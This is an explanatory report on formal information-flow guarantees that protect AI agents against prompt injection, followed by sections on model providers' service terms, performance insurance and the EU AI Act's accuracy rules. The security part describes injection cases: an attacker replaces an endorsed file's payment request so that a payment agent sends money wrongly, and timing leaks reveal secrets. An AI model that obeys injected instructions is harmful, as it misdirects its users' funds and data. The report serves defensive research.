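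Two complications make the exact statement weaker. Models choose words at random, so the theorem compares probabilities instead of single results. A program may also stop early, for example because it breaks a policy, and untrusted data may affect whether that happens. Let $\mu(q)$ and $\nu(q)$ be the probabilities of a trusted result $q$ in the two runs. The theorem states that there are numbers $\omega(q)$ such that

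$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q), \quad \nu(q) \le \omega(q) \quad \text{for every } q, \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1$$

Suppose an agent chooses between suppliers A and B, and its choice is labelled trusted. Three different emails might lead to these probabilities:

| Email in the inbox | Pays A | Pays B | Stops without paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

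The first and second rows are compatible, with $\omega$ equal to 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The second email made the agent stop in some cases where it would have paid A, but never moved a payment from one supplier to the other. The first and third rows are incompatible, because $\omega$ would have to be at least 0.7 for A and at least 0.5 for B, which adds up to 1.2. The theorem therefore rules out an agent that behaves in both ways. If neither run ever stops early, the two sets of probabilities must be identical.

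The proof uses a version of the program that skips every step labeled untrusted and substitutes a dummy value. This version never uses the untrusted data, so it gives the same probabilities $\omega$ for both runs. Skipping steps cannot make a program finish less often, so each trusted result is at least as likely in this version as in the real runs.

### What the proof leaves out

An attacker may still be able to stop the agent, and an observer can learn something from whether it stopped. One signal reveals little, but a program that keeps retrying can reveal a secret piece by piece. CaMeL's retry loop runs outside its label tracking and has this weakness, while LLMbda runs the loop inside the language.

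The guarantee also depends on people labelling data sources correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool. *SPA* (2026) raises a similar concern that when a system has detailed rules for each tool, its guarantees are only as good as those rules. LLMbda's theorem also treats tools and data sources as part of the program, but a real bank or website is outside it.

The largest exception is an instruction called `endorse`, which deliberately marks untrusted data as trusted so that the agent can use it in a protected action. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data can't expose secrets, but the endorsed data loses its integrity guarantee. The program can limit the damage by restricting the model to a fixed set of choices. If a model must sort an email into one of eight categories, an attacker who controls the email can choose the category but can't insert any other text.

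### The cost in usefulness

Without exceptions, the payment assistant could never pay an account number that it read from an invoice. Garby and colleagues measured this cost with an agent called Randori, which writes its plan before reading any outside data and practises it in a simulated bank. They used 16 banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and ran each three times, without attacks:

| Agent and model | Label checks | Tasks completed |
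|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | On, endorsement allowed | 36 of 48 |
| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | On, endorsement allowed | 36 of 48 |
| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | On, no endorsement | 30 of 48 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 |

Randori seems to offer protection with almost no loss in task performance, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse data (mark it as trusted), so the comparison isn't entirely even. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are at least about 20 percentage points. The drop in CaMeL's score is still in line with other results. Garby and colleagues cite a fall from 15 to 8 of 21 tasks for a system described in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026).

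One drawback is label creep, the gradual spread of strict labels through a system. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that pass data to one another and keep every label they receive. Spreading the work over more agents kept more of it free of the sensitive label. But if every agent can contact every other, going from 5 to 20 agents raises the number of connections to monitor from 10 to 190. No arrangement prevented label creep completely, so they conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation used no language model and counted actions taken under a sensitive label, not failed tasks.

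A different definition of security can let agents do more useful work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Noninterference forbids this because the reply depends on private data. Dongol instead compares the agent with an identical one whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the other agent. Sending the calendar is acceptable because a genuine meeting request would have revealed it anyway, but sending a password reset code is not.

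For agents that fix their plan in advance, Dongol proved that a program meets this definition if, before the agent reads any untrusted text, it permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys. Under this rule, the payment assistant couldn't pay anything after opening an invoice. Dongol also points out that a program that blocks every action would count as secure, so developers have to test separately whether the agent still completes its tasks.

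Asking the user for approval restores some of the lost usefulness, if the approval is specific. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply and the program then allows the next message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction then makes the model send private data under that approval. Approving the exact text prevents this, although someone who can observe the timing may still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply. A payment assistant should likewise ask for approval of a specific amount and account, not of "the next payment".

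### When a permitted action is wrong

Across three models, Randori with endorsement resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In two thirds of these runs, the attack needed a tool that the agent's plan would never have used, so the plan alone was enough to stop it. The remaining 423 runs covered only 47 pairs of task and attack, and both successful attacks came from the same pair.

In that pair, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent did what the user had asked, and the program allowed it because the plan had endorsed the file. Without endorsement, the program blocks both the attack and the genuine task. Labels can't separate the two cases, because both payment requests come from the same untrusted file. The program would need other evidence, such as a purchase order or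 a list of known suppliers.

The same gap exists without an attacker. If the model takes the subtotal from a genuine invoice instead of the total, and the program has endorsed the amount, the supplier receives the wrong sum and no rule is broken. The spending limit still bounds the loss. With a limit of €500 a day and a fixed list of recipients, an assistant fully controlled by an attacker could misdirect at most €15,000 in a 30-day month, all of it to suppliers the company already knows.

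## Who promises a level of accuracy today?

Large model providers promise some customers that the service will be available, but their standard terms don't promise correct answers. Some insurers will pay if an AI system falls below an agreed accuracy, which compensates for errors but doesn't prevent them. European law will require providers of certain systems to declare how accurate those systems are, though not before December 2027.

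### What providers promise about availability

A service-level agreement sets a measurable standard for a service and states what the customer receives if the provider misses it. Google Cloud promises in its *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* that most Gemini models will be available 99.5% of the time each month, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. If Google misses the target, the customer's only remedy is to claim a credit of 10% to 50% of that month's bill.

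A minute counts as downtime only if more than 5% of valid requests return a server error, and only as part of a period of at least five such minutes in a row. The content of the replies doesn't matter:

| What happens in a 30-day month | Uptime under the agreement | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Every request fails for 10 hours in a row | 98.6% | 25% |
| Every request fails for 2 hours in a row | 99.7% | None |
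| 4% of requests fail all month | 100% | None |
| Every reply arrives, and every answer is wrong | 100% | None |

OpenAI and Amazon make similar promises. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers reserved capacity with 99.9% uptime and a minimum speed, which is 50 tokens a second for GPT-5.5. Customers buy access to one fixed version of a model, which removes one change that could invalidate their own accuracy tests. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* offers credits if the service misses its monthly uptime target.

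Some services come with weaker guarantees or none. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* gives no speed guarantee for the newer GPT-6 Astra, even though customers pay extra for Fast mode. Anthropic's *Service tiers* offers only "best-effort availability" for standard requests. According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported about 99.05% availability over 90 days, or roughly 20 hours of disruption.

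### What the terms say about accuracy

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or error-free. Customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose before using it. They must also tell their own users that factual statements "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". This warning applies to a payment system that acts on an extracted total without checking it.

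OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 likewise gave no guarantee that content would be accurate and made customers solely responsible for evaluating it. A new version took effect in January 2026, and the disclaimer was still there in July, according to records on ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms. The 2025 agreement did promise that the service would match its documentation "in all material respects". That promise could cover a documented feature such as schema enforcement, but not whether the values in the fields are correct.

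Terms for agents and specialised products take the same approach. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for whatever the company's personal agents, called Dots, do on their behalf, including purchases. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* make customers solely responsible for verifying the output of the research tool Co-Scientist.

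Liability limits would keep any compensation small. Anthropic limits most claims to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits. A company that spends €2,000 a month on the model could recover at most €24,000, even if a misplaced decimal point had cost it €2 million. The company would first have to show that Anthropic broke the agreement, and a wrong total is not a breach by itself.

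Sellers of ordinary software often use similar disclaimers, but they usually document what each function should do. The provider of a general-purpose model can't state a meaningful error rate, because it doesn't know whether a customer will use the model to read invoices or write poems.

Anthropic and OpenAI accept financial responsibility for one property of outputs, which is whether they infringe someone's intellectual property. Both will defend business customers against infringement claims and pay the resulting damages. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from the customer's own inputs or modifications, and OpenAI excludes customers who ignored or turned off its filters. These terms resemble a software contract, but they guarantee payment rather than original output.

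### How performance insurance works

A company that sells a system for one specific task is in a better position to promise a level of accuracy, and it can insure that promise. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, has sold such cover since 2018 under the name aiSure. In February 2026 the specialist insurer Mosaic launched a product based on aiSure, with up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars in cover (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*).

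For a company that sells fraud detection to a bank, the insurance could work like this:

1. The seller guarantees that its system will detect at least 98% of fraudulent transactions, and agrees to pay the bank if it doesn't.
2. The insurer examines how the seller trains, monitors and updates the model. It then compares past predictions with what really happened, estimates the chance that the system will miss the target, and sets a premium.
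3. The policy states the 98% threshold. While it runs, the parties keep comparing the system's predictions with outcomes.
4. If the system falls below 98%, the seller owes the bank the agreed payment and the insurer covers it.

The insurance payment depends on a measured result, so nobody has to prove negligence or carry out a long investigation. The threshold differs between policies. In the Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, gives the examples of detecting 95% of manufacturing defects and valuing properties within 10% of the sale price.

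The right premium is very sensitive to the error rate. Suppose the bank has 1,000 fraudulent transactions a year, so the system may miss 20, and the seller owes €500,000 if the system misses more. If the system misses each fraud independently with a probability of 1.5%, the insurer has about an 8% chance of paying out and an expected cost of about €40,000 a year. At 2.5%, the chance is about 82% and the expected cost about €410,000. A past year with 20 misses would be roughly as likely under either rate, so the insurer needs more than one such year of data to tell them apart, and far more to estimate the rate of rare failures.

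In Bertram's examples, the right answer often turns up later, which it doesn't in many uses of language models. A house sells for a certain price, or a customer complains about a fraudulent charge. Even then, a fraud that nobody notices won't count against the system. When a model summarises a contract, there may be no later event that reveals a mistake, so someone has to grade the summaries. Both insurers say they cover generative AI, including its false statements, but the parties to such a policy would have to agree on what counts as false and who decides.

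### What the customer gets from the insurance

The insurance pays for wrong outputs but doesn't correct them. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a seller who guarantees to a bank that its system will catch *all* fraudulent transactions. Whenever the system misses one, the insurer pays for the loss. Munich Re writes on the same page that "No model can ever be perfect", so it doesn't expect the system to catch them all. The bank can rely on being paid, but a program that treats every unflagged transaction as honest will still be wrong about some of them.

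A policy with a threshold covers less. If the system detects exactly 98% of 1,000 frauds, the bank bears the cost of the other 20, which could include the largest. The bank could ask for a threshold based on the amount of money instead, but then a single large fraud might determine whether the insurer pays.

Munich Re also suggests that insured customers can skip long trials before buying a system. That makes sense if the payment would cover every loss that matters to them. Otherwise a trial is still useful because it shows how well the system does on the customer's own cases and which ones it gets wrong. An insurance payment also comes after the downstream system has acted, which is too late to help a patient who received the wrong drug.

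### When many customers use the same model

An insurer relies on most of its policies not paying out in the same year. Suppose it sells 100 policies, each with a 5% chance of a €1 million payout in a given year. If the payouts are independent, the insurer pays €5 million in an average year and more than €10 million in only about 1% of years. If all 100 customers use the same model and their policies always pay out together, the average is still €5 million, but the insurer pays €100 million in about one year in 20 and nothing in the others.

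Real customers of one model would fall somewhere in between, because they have different data and thresholds. If their shared error rate stays the same, the insurer can include it in every premium. The danger is a change that affects all customers at once, such as a new model version released under an old name or an attack that works on every customer's system. Spreading the policies over models from several companies would help, but only partly, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

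Past results give little warning of a failure that would hit all customers of the same model together. If 100 such customers all had three good years, that is closer to three years of evidence about this kind of failure than to 300.

Insurers can't yet judge the size of the problem from claims. Allianz's *AI Risk* reports few confirmed losses from AI so far, partly because AI's involvement is hard to prove, and warns that even a small error rate can quickly cause many incidents when companies use a system at scale. Even with a €15 million limit on each policy, 100 policies covering the same model could cost an insurer €1.5 billion. The insurer can also limit its total exposure to any one model, or require a new assessment after each update.

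### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, which go to the organisations that use the system. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. They also include certain safety-related systems in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An invoice reader would normally be in neither group.

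The duty falls on the company that puts the high-risk system on the market under its own name. If that company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model, it must itself establish the accuracy of the whole tool, and the model provider's terms will probably disclaim the accuracy of the model, which is the most important part.

The Act defines a system's performance by its intended purpose. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider describes. The declared figure therefore comes with conditions, much like a bound. Articles 10, 13 and 15 together cover most parts of a usable bound, but leave important details open:

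| Part of a bound | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Property | A relevant accuracy metric | Which metric |
| Limit | An appropriate level of accuracy | How high that is |
| Population | An intended purpose and sufficiently representative test data | How representative is sufficient |
| Evidence | Testing and validation | How many tests, and with what confidence |
| Assumptions | Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy | How much each one matters |

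The evidence row matters because one provider could declare 95% accuracy after getting 19 of 20 test cases right, and another after getting 19,000 of 20,000 right. With 95% confidence, the first result shows only that the error rate is below about 22%, while the second shows that it is below about 5.3%. The Act requires providers to keep test reports for the authorities, but a customer who sees only the declared 95% can't tell the two results apart.

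A provider that declares 95% accuracy commits to a figure that authorities can check against its tests and the system's later performance, but it doesn't promise that 95 of a customer's next 100 outputs will be right. The provider has to monitor the system after selling it and correct it if it no longer meets the requirements. Authorities can fine the provider or have the system withdrawn. Article 15 doesn't entitle the customer to compensation for a wrong output, so compensation depends on the contract and on other liability law, where the declared figure might serve as evidence.

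### Why providers don't have to declare accuracy yet

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general requirements into procedures providers can follow. If a provider complies with an official harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For accuracy, such a standard would need to explain how to choose a metric, draw a test sample and report uncertainty. It could hardly set one minimum accuracy for both recruitment tools and medical devices.

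The standards were late, as were other guidance and the national authorities that enforce the rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, gives these delays as the reason for postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 15:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

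The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit parts of Article 15 for some Annex I products, if the laws for those products already protect people at least as well.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply get a further exemption. The provider can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The amendment's explanation of this rule doesn't address whether replacing the language model inside a system counts as a significant change. If it does, many of these systems will lose the exemption quickly, because model providers retire old versions.
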